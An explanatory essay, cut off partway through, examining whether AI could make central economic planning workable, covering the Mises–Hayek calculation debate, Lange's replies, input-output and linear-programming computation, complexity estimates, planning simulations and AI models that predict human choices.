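# Could AI replace human economic decision-makers, and would one system then plan the economy?

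## What would it mean for an AI to plan an economy, and why was central planning thought impossible?

In a centrally planned economy, one decision-maker allocates resources according to a plan, instead of many owners exchanging them. The Soviet Union built such an economy in the late 1920s and early 1930s, and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe adopted the system after the Second World War. Long before those economies failed, the Austrian economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek had argued that no planner, however able or well-meaning, could do the job well, because of limits on what a planner can calculate and know. In recent years economists, lawyers and journalists have therefore asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) could make central planning workable. If an AI could model the economy better than people do, would their decisions also pass to it, and would a single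 system end up determining what markets now determine?

### Who decides

An economic decision-maker is a person, firm, government agency or AI that decides what to produce, what to buy, what price to charge or where to invest. A decision right is the recognised authority to make one of these decisions. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) gives the example of a café franchise, where either the local manager or the head office may own the shop and its ovens, and the owner has the last word on how to use them. A planner is a person, body or AI system that draws up a central plan and enforces it. A system that only forecasts the economy, however accurately, is therefore not a planner. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts for itself or for an owner, for example by buying and selling.

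Every economy involves planning in the everyday sense of the word. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, took the dispute to be about whether one authority plans for the whole system or many people plan separately. He called monopoly a halfway house between the two, since a single organisation plans for an industry. A large company plans a great deal internally but still depends on an outside market. Hayek's example was the big mechanised plant that has to buy tiles for its roof and stationery for its forms.

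"AI running the economy" can mean three things that are easily confused. In the first, AI only advises. The purchasing manager at a food-can factory asks an AI how much tin to order, then decides for herself. In the second, the factory's owners let an AI agent order the tin, and the mine, the smelter and the rival factory each use their own agents. No human decides anything about tin, but the owners still trade with one another and there is no central plan. In the third, one AI system decides how much tin the mine digs, which factory gets it and who goes without. Only the third case involves an AI planner. Evidence that AIs make better purchasing managers than people do would support the second arrangement at least as well as the third.

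### How prices coordinate strangers

Hayek also used tin to illustrate what markets do. Suppose that somewhere in the world a new use for tin turns up, or a large source of it disappears. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A manufacturer who uses tin doesn't need to know which of these happened. The higher price leads him to use less and switch to another material where he can. Demand for that material goes up, and so does its price, so people who have never bought tin begin to economise on the substitute. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction without anyone ordering them to, though perhaps only a handful know the original cause.

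Hayek was impressed by how little each participant in a market had to know. He compared a producer to an engineer watching a few dials. He did not think markets adjusted perfectly to change, and he allowed that a single mind with all the information might have reached the same result. But he argued that even that mind could not rework the entire plan after every small change. It would have to assign a number to each scarce resource and consult those numbers, which would be close to using prices.

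### The socialist calculation debate

The socialist calculation debate, over whether a planner could manage without market prices, began with Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Mises imagined a state that owns all the means of production. He allowed that citizens could receive coupons for consumer goods and swap them, cigars for cigarettes, so that these goods would have exchange values. He also allowed that money could circulate, and that the authorities might even know exactly which goods people want most. But because the state never sells means of production such as machines and coal mines, no prices can form for them.

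His example was a state deciding whether to build a new railway line, and along which route. The line will make some transport cheaper, but building it will use up labour, iron, coal and machines. A private company can add up both sides in money. A planner without prices for those things has only lists of physical quantities with no common unit, and cannot tell whether the line saves more than it uses up. The planner can still build it, but nobody will know, beforehand or afterwards, whether it was a waste. The calculation argument is that without markets for capital goods (the machines, materials and buildings used to make other goods), there are no prices with which to compare ways of producing.

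Mises considered two solutions and rejected both. The first was to count costs in hours of labour. Suppose one product takes eight hours of work and two units of a scarce raw material, another takes nine hours and one unit, and each unit of the material takes an hour to produce. Both products would then cost ten hours, although one uses twice as much of the scarce material. The second solution was to have state enterprises trade with each other, so that a coal syndicate, for example, would sell to an iron syndicate. Mises thought that real prices would form only if each syndicate owned what it sold, and then the economy would no longer be socialist.

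A powerful computer might answer part of this argument. Mises wrote that no single mind can master all the possibilities of production and value each one without some system of computation, and perhaps a machine could. The rest of the argument concerns prices that do not exist because no trade has taken place, and greater speed does not by itself supply them. Mises also conceded, though later writers seldom mention it, that if nothing ever changed, a socialist state could carry on with the arrangement the market had left behind. The calculation argument therefore applies only where tastes, techniques and supplies keep changing, as they do in every real economy.

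The Polish economist Oskar Lange gave the best-known socialist reply in 1936 and 1937, and Abba Lerner argued along the same lines. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown that a set of simultaneous equations could describe a socialist economy in equilibrium, and that the solution would include a price for everything. Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could in practice solve thousands of equations at once. Lange proposed to let the economy find the solution by trial and error. A Central Planning Board announces a price for every input. The managers of state enterprises treat these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest method of production, and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals the price. Consumers buy what they like. The Board raises the price of any good that runs short and lowers the price of any good that piles up, and then everyone tries again.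 The French economist Léon Walras had described ordinary markets moving towards equilibrium in the same way.

Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023) explains why socialists wanted to imitate a market. They reasoned that economists could now write down what a market would do, and that a government could make the same calculation and then consider doing something else, since the market's outcome was not necessarily the best one for society. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Lange expected that incomes would be more equal, because nobody would live off capital, and that long-term investment would no longer follow passing swings of opinion.

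Lange agreed with Mises that the Board could not work without prices for capital goods, and said socialists owed Mises a statue in its great hall for making them see this. But he denied that these prices had to come from trade between private owners. Hayek replied in 1940 by asking why the head of a state enterprise would look for the cheapest method or report costs honestly. Checking would take a great many controllers, who would need to know how each enterprise could have been run as well as how it was run.

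Five years later, in the 1945 essay, Hayek made a different objection. He accepted the mathematical economists' premise that, with all the relevant information in one place, finding the best use of resources is a problem "purely of logic". But he argued that the facts a planner needs are scattered among people and nobody can bring them together in one mind. This is the knowledge argument. It concerns knowledge "of the particular circumstances of time and place" rather than scientific knowledge, the best of which a committee of experts might well hold. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows that a certain machine is idle. Such facts go out of date quickly, and statistics lose them because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in location or quality. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig read the argument as also covering tacit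 knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words.

A planner might respond by leaving such decisions to the "man on the spot", and Hayek agreed that this was necessary. But that man knows only his own surroundings. He also needs to know how scarce his materials have become everywhere else, and he can learn this from prices.

Hayek's argument may show only that central planning was very hard for the planners of 1945, rather than impossible in principle. He wrote that the data "can never be so given" to a single mind, which sounds like a claim of principle, but several of his reasons, such as the coarseness of statistics and the time it takes to inform a central board, look more like facts about how information travelled in his day. In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli (2024) suggests that the debate has revived because neither Mises nor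 Hayek gave a clear and conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle. That seems fair, at least of the knowledge argument, and it leaves open whether AI could make planning possible.

In "The Computer and the Market", published in 1967, two years after his death, Lange wrote that he could now answer Hayek and Robbins much more simply, by putting the equations on an electronic computer and getting the solution in less than a second. He thought the market was itself a kind of computer, but a slow, pre-electronic one that was prone to cycles. The rest of the essay is more cautious. Lange admitted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and that for these "the old-fashioned market" would have to do. Consumer goods would stay on the market, and its actual working would have to confirm the computer's forecasts. He gave the computer the task of planning investment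 over many years, which he thought markets had never managed. For this it would calculate shadow prices. A shadow price is the gain in a plan's objective from one more unit of a scarce resource, and it is calculated from the plan itself, without any trade. The essay answered Hayek's doubt in the 1930s that anyone could solve the equations, but it did not address the later objection that nobody would know what numbers to put into them.

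Governments showed some interest in the idea. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, and that the CIA was alarmed enough to set up a task force. Chile went further in the early 1970s, when it tried to manage factories and raw materials from a control room in Santiago. Pinochet's coup ended the project, so it is poor evidence for or against the idea.

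### The question reopened

The current revival of interest in planning began before chatbots. New Left Review's *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* discusses a pro-capitalist book which argued that data would replace prices as the economy's organising principle. The Chinese legal scholar Feng Xiang drew a socialist conclusion in *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism* (2018). He expected AI to cause mass unemployment, which would force the state to take over AI, and he thought that AI's capacity to process information would finally make "a planned economy that actually works" achievable.

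The economist Daron Acemoglu argued against AI central planning in Project Syndicate in 2023. He wrote that even an AI that could do all the market's computing would leave too much power at the centre, and that Stalin's famine in Ukraine did not come from a failure to compute the right allocation. He worried more about large companies that were already using AI to centralise information. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argued that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning by turning local knowledge into data that a head office can store and copy.

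In the summer of 2026, *Financial Times* columnist Martin Sandbu asked whether AI undermines the strongest argument against a planned economy. He wrote that AI might predict who wants, needs or can produce what "better than market prices could ever summarise". Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* quotes this passage and attacks it. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), from the Dutch pension company APG, grants that AI might solve today's information problem, but objects that much of the relevant information does not exist until entrepreneurs have tried things and failed.

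Some of the opposition comes from inside the AI industry. The economist Donald Boudreaux, writing as DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek, quotes a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report on the company Thinking Machines. Citing Hayek, the company said central planning fails because productive knowledge is local, fleeting and privately held, "not because of insufficient intelligence." In HumanProgress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*, Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke object to the idea that coordination is a problem with an optimal answer that a computer could find.

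### The argument in steps

These writers are often arguing about different claims. Laid end to end, the claims make up one argument for the conclusion that a single AI will plan the economy:

1. A machine can compute a plan for a whole economy, given the necessary facts.
2. An AI can gather those facts, including the ones that people and firms now hold privately or cannot put into words.
3. The planner can compare ways of producing without market prices for capital goods, and can find new products and methods without competing entrepreneurs.
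4. AI takes economic decisions better than people do, and decision rights pass from people to AI for that reason.
5. One system, and not many, ends up holding those rights.

Steps 1 to 3 are an answer to Mises and Hayek. If all three held, they would show that an AI planner could do the job, but not whether one will ever get it. Steps 4 and 5 are predictions about power and ownership, and they do not strictly depend on the first three. Owners might turn every decision over to AI agents even if no machine could plan the whole economy. A system that somehow gained control of everything could also plan badly for a long time, as the Soviet state did.

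The economist Alex Tabarrok makes the main reply to the argument in Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025). He argues that AIs will themselves buy and sell, so any AI that tried to plan the economy would have to foresee the decisions of all the others. He expects that no AI will be far enough ahead of the rest to do that.

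## Can a plan for a whole economy be computed?

Suppose a planner already knows every production method, every stock of materials, and everything people want. The planner must still compute a plan. How hard that is depends on the goal, because finding a feasible plan is far easier than finding the best one.

### Making a plan add up

Industries use each other's products. Coal mines need steel, steelworks need coal, and both use some of their own output. A planner who wants more coal for households must also order more steel, then more coal to make that steel, and so on. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief recorded these dependencies in a table, and most governments now publish tables of this kind, with entries measured in money.

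Each column of the table is a recipe. Here is one for an imaginary economy with two industries:

| | To make 1 unit of coal | To make 1 unit of steel |
|---|---|---|
| Coal used | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Steel used | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Call this table A. Let d be final demand, the amounts that households and other final users want: 50 units of coal and 20 of steel. Let x be gross output, which includes everything the industries use up themselves. Leontief's equation is x = Ax + d. In words, gross output equals what industry uses plus what final users get. For the two industries it becomes:

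coal = 0.2 × coal + 0.3 × steel + 50

steel = 0.4 × coal + 0.1 × steel + 20

The solution is 85 units of coal and 60 of steel. Producing those amounts uses 35 units of coal (17 + 18), which leaves 50, and 40 units of steel (34 + 6), which leaves 20.

There are two ways to calculate the total outputs. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in schools, removes one unknown at a time until only one is left. The other method works in rounds. The planner first orders the final goods, 50 units of coal and 20 of steel. Making those uses up 16 units of coal and 22 of steel, so the planner orders these too. Making the second batch uses up 9.8 and 8.6, and the third 4.54 and 4.78. After ten rounds, the orders add up to within a tenth of a unit of the exact totals, 85 and 60. The orders shrink because this economy produces more than it uses up. If making a unit of coal used up more than a unit of coal,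 directly and indirectly, the orders would grow forever and no level of output could meet the demand.

The choice of method makes no difference with two industries, but it matters enormously with millions of products. In 1993 the economist Allin Cottrell and the computer scientist Paul Cockshott argued that advances in computing had made effective socialist planning possible, in a passage that Econlib quotes to dispute. Their case depends on the table being sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. For example, a bakery uses flour and electricity but no tin ore, so its entry for tin ore is zero.

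For an economy with ten million products, each made with a hundred others, Gaussian elimination needs about 700 billion billion arithmetical operations, because the work grows with the cube of the number of products. The method of rounds can skip all the inputs a product doesn't use, so thirty rounds take about 60 billion operations, some ten billion times fewer. An ordinary laptop could finish them within a minute or so. If the error halves each round, as it roughly does for coal and steel, thirty rounds reduce it about a billionfold.

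### Choosing the best plan

Leontief's equation allows only one fixed method of producing each good, so the planner has no alternatives to choose from. If the required output takes more labour or machinery than there is, the planner learns that the plan is impossible, but not what to cut. Linear programming deals with both problems. It maximises a weighted sum, such as the total worth of everything produced, within limits on the resources used.

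Suppose a planner has 100 machine-hours and 80 tonnes of steel. A tractor takes two machine-hours and a tonne of steel, and a pump takes one of each. The planner values a tractor at 5 points and a pump at 3. If the planner makes only tractors, the machine-hours run out after 50 tractors, worth 250 points. If the planner makes only pumps, the steel runs out after 80 pumps, worth 240. The best plan is 20 tractors and 60 pumps, which uses up both resources and is worth 280.

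If the planner has one more machine-hour, the best plan becomes 21 tractors and 59 pumps. Its value rises by 2 points to 282, so the shadow price of a machine-hour is 2 points. With one more tonne of steel instead, the best plan is 19 tractors and 62 pumps. Its value rises by 1 point to 281, so the shadow price of a tonne of steel is 1 point. The planner doesn't have to repeat this calculation for every resource, because the method that finds the best plan also produces the shadow prices. At these prices, each product's inputs cost exactly what the product is worth. A tractor's two machine-hours and one tonne of steel cost 5 points, and a pump's one machine-hour and one tonne cost 3. A resource that the plan does not use up has a shadow price of zero.

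Shadow prices let people judge a proposal without seeing the whole plan. Suppose an engineer suggests making a generator, worth 4 points, from one machine-hour and three tonnes of steel. At shadow prices those inputs are worth 5 points, so making the generator would displace more value than it added.

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was asked by a plywood trust how to divide different kinds of timber among its machines. In 1939 he found that every best plan comes with a set of valuations for the resources it uses, and he later argued that the whole Soviet economy should use them. He shared the Nobel prize in economics in 1975. Soviet planners, though, went on matching the supply of each good with its uses by hand on balance sheets, which the blog post *Optimizing things in the USSR* describes as a bit of a trainwreck.

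Kantorovich's result answers one part of Mises's argument, because it lets a planner compare coal, machines and labour in a common unit without any trade in them. But the shadow prices depend on the 5 points and the 3 points the planner chose, so it does not follow that they can replace market prices.

### The claim of 10.5 quintillion years

Critics of planning often cite a very large number to argue that the calculation is hopeless. Boboc, an economist at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, cites it in reply to a *Financial Times* article about AI and planning, saying the world's leading supercomputers would need 10.5 quintillion years to do the calculation (a quintillion is a one followed by 18 zeros).

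The number comes from Engelhardt (2013), in *Central Planning's Computation Problem*. He left out production and assumed the computer had perfect information about everyone's preferences. It only had to divide 80,000 kinds of consumer goods among six billion people to maximize their total satisfaction, or utility. One equation for each combination of person and good makes 480 trillion equations. He assumed the computer would use Gaussian elimination, in which the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of equations, and run at the combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers of 2013. His formula and stated speed give about ten quintillion years, so his arithmetic is roughly right. He added that even computers ten billion times faster, which he took to be beyond the physical limit, would need about a billion years.

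The mistake is in the method. Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, pointed out that Gaussian elimination doesn't even apply to this problem. It solves sets of equations, whereas here the computer must also respect 480 trillion inequalities, because nobody can receive a negative number of shoes. He proposed a method that works in rounds:

1. Give everyone an equal share of every good.
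2. For each good, work out how much each person would gain from a little more of it, and take the average.
3. Move the good from people who would gain less than the average to people who would gain more, giving nothing to anyone whose share would turn negative, and scale the shares so that they add up to the supply.
4. Repeat until total utility has almost stopped rising.

The work grows in proportion to the number of people times the number of goods, rather than cubically. On one core of Cottrell's desktop computer, a thousand people and a thousand goods took 0.6 seconds, and ten thousand of each took about a minute. The calculation needed only three or four rounds, whatever the size. Engelhardt's world is about five million times larger than the biggest case Cottrell ran, but a supercomputer performing a quadrillion operations a second is roughly a million times faster than the desktop.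 Cottrell concluded that the calculation for Engelhardt's world would take about five minutes.

Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, conceded that Gaussian elimination had been a bad choice. They also found that Cottrell's reply had mistakenly treated each good separately, while Engelhardt's problem allows goods to affect one another's value. For example, a baseball bat is worth more to someone who has a ball. If every good can interact with every other, the computation for each person grows with the square of the number of goods. They still conclude that supercomputers are too slow, because they think the true problem is far larger than the 2013 version and because the computers would need too much electricity.

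Their correction is fair, but it doesn't bring back the original figure of 10.5 quintillion years, which its author has given up. By their own formula, working out everyone's utility once, for 80,000 goods and six billion people, takes about 10²⁰ operations. That would take more than a day on Cottrell's supercomputer and about two minutes on the fastest machine when they wrote, which was roughly a thousand times faster. Storing a table of all the interactions would be harder than the arithmetic, but this table would be sparse too, because most pairs of goods, such as bats and toothpaste, hardly interact.

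Cottrell also objected to the problem itself. Almost all socialist theorists, including Lange, leave consumer goods to some kind of market. No market maximises total utility, since traders make only the swaps that benefit both sides, so if failing at this task ruled out planners, it would also rule out markets.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, considered a more realistic problem, a linear programme for the Soviet economy, which reportedly had about 12 million distinct products. He generously assumed that a computer could find the best plan for 12 million variables in one second. The time that good algorithms can guarantee grows roughly as the 3.5th power of the number of variables, so a problem a thousand times larger would take about 30 billion seconds, or a thousand years. The problem easily grows that large once the planner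 has to arrange deliveries. A factory in Omsk cannot use a ball bearing that is in Minsk, so the planner must treat the same product in different places, and in different months, as different goods.

Shalizi's estimate does not contradict Cottrell and Cockshott, because they did an easier calculation. They start from a fixed list of final goods and work out what industry must produce to supply it, whereas Shalizi's computer has to find the best of all feasible plans. Real problems, especially sparse ones, also tend to take less time to solve than the guaranteed maximum. A planner could accept an approximate answer, or plan each region separately and then adjust the flows between regions. Shalizi's thousand-year estimate therefore counts much less against a planner who would accept a good plan than against one who promises the best plan for every product in every town.

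### Big factories, indivisible choices and the market's own problem

Linear programming is fast because it assumes, often falsely, that doubling output takes exactly twice the inputs and that half a factory produces half as much as a whole one. If this is true, a mixture of two workable plans is also workable. A computer can then improve a plan in small steps, and when no small step helps, it has found the best plan.

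This property fails when there are increasing returns. Suppose that one large steelworks makes steel more cheaply than ten small ones. A planner who starts with ten small works and moves a little production from one to another sees costs rise, and concludes that the present arrangement is best. Small changes would have to pass through worse plans before reaching the better one. The computer therefore has to examine very different plans separately, with no guarantee that it hasn't missed a better one.

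Indivisible choices cause similar trouble. In Mises's example, a state either builds a railway line or it doesn't. With 300 such decisions there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call these problems NP-hard. Nobody has found a method that solves every case without the computing time growing extremely fast as the number of choices rises, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Shadow prices also become less useful. If a railway needs ten tonnes of steel and the planner has eight, a ninth tonne adds nothing, but a tenth lets the planner build the whole railway.

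NP-hardness need not stop a planner from finding a plan that is provably close to the best one. The planner can first solve a version of the problem that allows fractions of a project, such as half a railway. This is quick, and the answer sets a ceiling on what any real plan could achieve. If a real plan comes within 1 per cent of that ceiling, further searching can gain at most 1 per cent. Airlines and electricity grid operators schedule their operations this way every day. Because the problem is NP-hard, nobody can promise that the method will get this close for every possible economy.

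Markets also face a computing problem. In economic theory, an ideal competitive market reaches an equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply matches demand for every good. Economists have proved that such prices exist under standard assumptions, which exclude increasing returns, but this doesn't prove that a market can find them. In 1960 Herbert Scarf constructed small economies in which raising the prices of scarce goods and lowering the prices of plentiful ones makes prices cycle for ever without reaching equilibrium. Lange had wanted his Central Planning Board to adjust prices this way, and Walras had held that markets do so.

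In 2009 Xi Chen and colleagues proved the more general result that finding equilibrium prices is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD, even when traders have fairly simple preferences. Problems in this class always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. The buyers, sellers and computers in a market are also carrying out a procedure, so if no fast procedure exists, trading can't find equilibrium prices quickly in every case either.

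A defender of markets can reply that real markets never reach equilibrium and don't need to. Hayek did not think they adjusted perfectly. This is a good reply, but a planner can likewise say that a plan doesn't need to be optimal. Once neither side claims to find the optimum, they need to compare their approximations, and theorems about worst cases can't show whose are better.

A stronger claim would be that the planner's problem is undecidable, meaning that no computer could solve every case of it, however long it ran. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) translates the foundations of Mises's economics into formal logic and checks by computer that the axioms do not contradict one another. It also defines the calculation argument as a decision problem, that of determining whether any feasible allocation in a given economy reaches a given target.

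The theorems they prove in this paper concern individual choice, for instance that every choice has an opportunity cost, and that each extra unit of a good serves a less urgent want. Their system does not yet include production, exchange or money, and they prove nothing about the planner's problem. They announce the undecidability result as future work. They plan to show that every computer program can be imitated by some economy, so a general method for solving the planner's problem would also determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

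Even if the proof succeeds, it will have little bearing on actual planning. It would show that no single method gives the right answer for every economy the axioms allow, including economies that run forever, but the plan for a particular country could still be computable. With a finite list of projects and a five-year horizon, a computer could in principle check every case, although that might take far too long.

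### Replanning every day

*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) treats planning as a control problem, more like steering a robot, instead of a problem solved once for an economy that stands still during the calculation. In control theory terms, the *state* of the economy is a list of what is in stock, and the planner's *action* is a production target for each industry. A model based on Leontief's table predicts how the targets will change the stocks, and a *reward* measures how well people's needs were met, with a deduction for side effects such as pollution. Each night the planner draws up a plan for the year ahead, but it follows that plan for only a day before measuring what happened and planning again. Mistakes in the model therefore do less damage than they would in a five-year plan.

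Samothrakis changes Leontief's table in two ways. First, citizens belong to consumption profiles, each with its own bundle of goods, so the planner doesn't need a separate list for every person. Second, the recipes can change with the scale of production. Each factory reports a curve instead of a single number, and the computer solves the equation in rounds, updating the recipes each time. The plan's main score is the score of the worst-supplied good in the worst-supplied profile, so plenty of one good cannot make up for a shortage of another.

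His program solved the basic equation on a desktop computer in under 20 seconds with up to 50,000 industrial goods, 5,000 final goods and 200 profiles. He could have used a neural network for this step, but saw no clear advantage. The data were invented, and the timing covers only the equation, not a year of nightly plans for a real economy. He simulated the planning itself only for an imaginary village of 1,300 people with three products. When he randomly removed part of the village's stock, plans that invested too little collapsed and never recovered.

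His aims are also modest. The plan would supply basic goods alongside a market. He leaves out scarce goods because he sees no good way to calculate who should have them. He assumes that everyone involved wants the plan to succeed.

Samothrakis regards Chile's Project Cybersyn as the closest anyone has come to running such a system. The British management theorist Stafford Beer led it from 1971. Factories sent daily figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, where software flagged unusual readings and passed them to a higher level if the factory didn't fix the problem in time. Beer's team also built a prototype control room. People made the decisions, and no computer ever calculated an optimal plan for the country. Glushkov's design for the Soviet network had a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 local ones. The leadership never fully funded it, and ministries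 built separate systems that mostly could not exchange data.

### A planner against a simulated market

A direct comparison between a planner and a market would be more useful than timings. Fernández Salguero attempted one in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (June 2026). His program creates imaginary economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms, then exposes them to disruptions such as cyber-attacks, corruption and transport failures. The planner works from demand figures that are off by about 3 per cent on average, solves Leontief's equation and gives priority to essential goods. In the market version, firms adjust their output over ten rounds while prices respond to shortages. An augmented "meta-market" has steadier prices and a larger reserve supply. A separate function scores each system on eleven measures, including unmet demand, inequality and administrative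 cost, and combines the scores into a single loss, where lower is better.

In the ten main economies, the planner's mean loss was 0.1018, compared with 0.3072 for the market and 0.2679 for the meta-market. The planner also performed best in five further economies and in another hundred, and even when a search procedure looked for the disruptions that would increase its loss most.

Fernández Salguero himself warns against taking this as evidence for planning. He lists the choices in the design that favour the planner:

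- The planner knows which sectors depend on which. The firms never buy inputs from one another at all, so the two systems are not running the same economy.
- The program assigns firms to sectors at random. In a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm, and no firm can enter them, however high the price goes.
- The planner raises supplies of essential goods towards 94 per cent of demand wherever capacity allows, and unmet essential demand is one of the things on which the judge puts extra weight. The market has no rationing and no emergency purchasing.
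- The judge also counts violations of people's rights, but the program fixes the planner's violations at zero.
- Four of the five types of economy in the follow-up test had already appeared in the main one.

He also notes that the judge creates an accounting problem by comparing the planner's gross output with final demand. In the coal and steel example, the judge would credit the planner with 85 units of coal against a demand for 50, although industry has already burned 35 of the 85.

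The empty sectors alone could explain much of the result, because a market in which two-fifths of industries have no producers and no new firms may enter will leave many people without what they need. In a simulated fuel crisis, the market left 78 per cent of essential demand unmet, against 8 per cent for the planner. Fernández Salguero attributes the gap to the planner's rule for essential goods and the market's missing firms. A hundred more economies generated by the same program cannot correct this bias, because they all share it.

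The program solved Leontief's equation for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, a result that does not depend on the contest. He concludes that calculation is not the main obstacle for static problems of this size. To make the contest fair, he proposes requiring the planner and firms to obtain their inputs through the same production network, letting firms enter empty sectors at a cost, and having the judge count only what reaches final users. He expects the planner would then win less often.

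## Could an AI gather the knowledge that people and firms hold?

The plans in the last section all started from known recipes, stocks and wants. Hayek's knowledge argument is about how a planner would come to know them. His foreman knows of an idle machine that nobody outside the workshop knows about. Suppose the foreman can tell from its sound that the machine will run safely at half speed but not at full speed, though he can't explain how. Suppose also that it will be free only until Thursday. He may not want to mention it, because a spare machine is useful when another one breaks down.

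The knowledge a planner needs is scattered, partly tacit and short-lived, and the people who hold it may have reasons to misreport it. Hayek's 1945 essay covers all of these problems except misreporting, which he had raised against Lange in 1940. They need different remedies. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll 2026) distinguishes people who withhold what they know from people who would share it but cannot put it into words. A bonus might persuade the foreman to report the idle machine, but it won't help him describe the sound.

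### Recording what happens

Computers have removed much of the need to lump unlike things together, which Hayek criticised statistics for doing. A database can hold every pallet, lorry and sale as a separate entry with its place and time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take Hayek's own examples, such as half-empty journeys and surplus stock, and argue that the person on the spot no longer necessarily knows more about them than a distant executive. They point to Walmart's Data Café in Bentonville, Arkansas, where machine-learning systems analyse detailed sales records from the shops.

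In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, Gmeiner and Harper say they think an AI would have enough data, though they don't believe it could match a market. Many factories already monitor production in real time, and smartphones track where people go and what they look at. They think that in many cases only the law prevents a planner from getting these records. Sensors can also report every second, whereas Chile's factories reported daily.

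Complete data are easier to get than clean data, though, and Gmeiner and Harper worry that errors will spread along supply chains. Suppose the planner in the coal and steel economy records that a unit of steel takes 0.25 units of coal, when it really takes 0.3. The planner then orders about 81 units of coal and 58 of steel, and households receive 47 units of coal instead of 50. A planner who measures stocks every day would notice the shortage and could correct the recipe, but the wrong recipe would be harder to find among millions. A firm that makes this kind of mistake, unlike the planner, mainly harms itself.

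Sensors also record only what happened. The till shows that a customer bought peppermint ice cream, but not what she would have bought at a higher price, or whether she wanted a flavour the shop didn't stock. A planner could fill some of these gaps by experiment, as retailers do when they vary their prices. In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling objects more broadly that data are an incomplete substitute for knowledge, because people create data by perceiving, judging and then acting within a system of prices. She concludes that AI cannot do economic calculation without human input. She may be right, but her argument doesn't rule out a planner that keeps asking people for input. Better sensors also wouldn't show how much each resource is worth in its other uses. According to *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, only competitive bidding reveals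 this, so the records of an economy without markets would lack it.

### Learning a skill from its traces

Tacit skills used to be hard to automate because programmers could only automate rules that somebody could state. Machine learning doesn't need stated rules. Given thousands of recorded support calls and their outcomes, a model can learn which replies calm an angry customer, even if the best employees have never worked out what they do differently. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite systems that learn this way from transcripts, driving data from autonomous vehicles, and recordings of where experts look. A company can then copy the skill at almost no cost, which in their model makes centralized decisions more attractive.

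But an AI can learn such a skill only from recorded data, and it usually needs a lot. What the foreman hears isn't recorded until someone fixes a microphone to the machine, and a model would then need recordings of many breakdowns. These could come from a thousand factories that use the same type of machine, but a workshop with the only machine of its kind would have too few breakdowns to record.

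A planner doesn't need most tacit skills. It doesn't need to know how to weld, for example, only how much a particular welder can do in a day, which is easy to record. The hardest tacit knowledge to do without is probably people's knowledge of what they want, since they often discover it only when they choose. Researchers have been testing whether AI can predict those choices.

### Predicting people

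The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and trained Llama further to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices. The additional training took about five days on a single processor.

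The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back from training. On average (using a geometric mean), it assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice the person made, compared with 56 per cent for the original Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

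Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments outside its training data. When they changed a familiar task about spaceships into one about magic carpets, Centaur still assigned a probability of about 60 per cent to the choices people actually made, compared with 54 for the psychologists' model. It also did well on a gambling task with three options, although no task in the training data had exactly three. On logical reasoning questions, which they had deliberately left out of the training, the figure fell to 19 per cent, compared with 15 for the original Llama.

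Critics mostly dispute whether Centaur explains how the mind works. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, described one of Centaur's key tasks to other language models that had no special training on it. In some comparisons, those models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. A planner might not care whether a model thinks as people do, so long as it predicts their choices. The criticism matters more when circumstances change, because a model that has learned patterns without their causes can fail when the patterns shift. The experiments in Centaur's training data are also far simpler than most economic choices, and the data contain nothing about any particular person's rent, health or plans.

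Park, Zou and colleagues collected information of that kind for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants filled in surveys and played games for real money, then repeated both two weeks later. The researchers gave each person's interview and survey answers to a language model and told it to respond as that person would. They have since updated the study, and its results now come from Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model.

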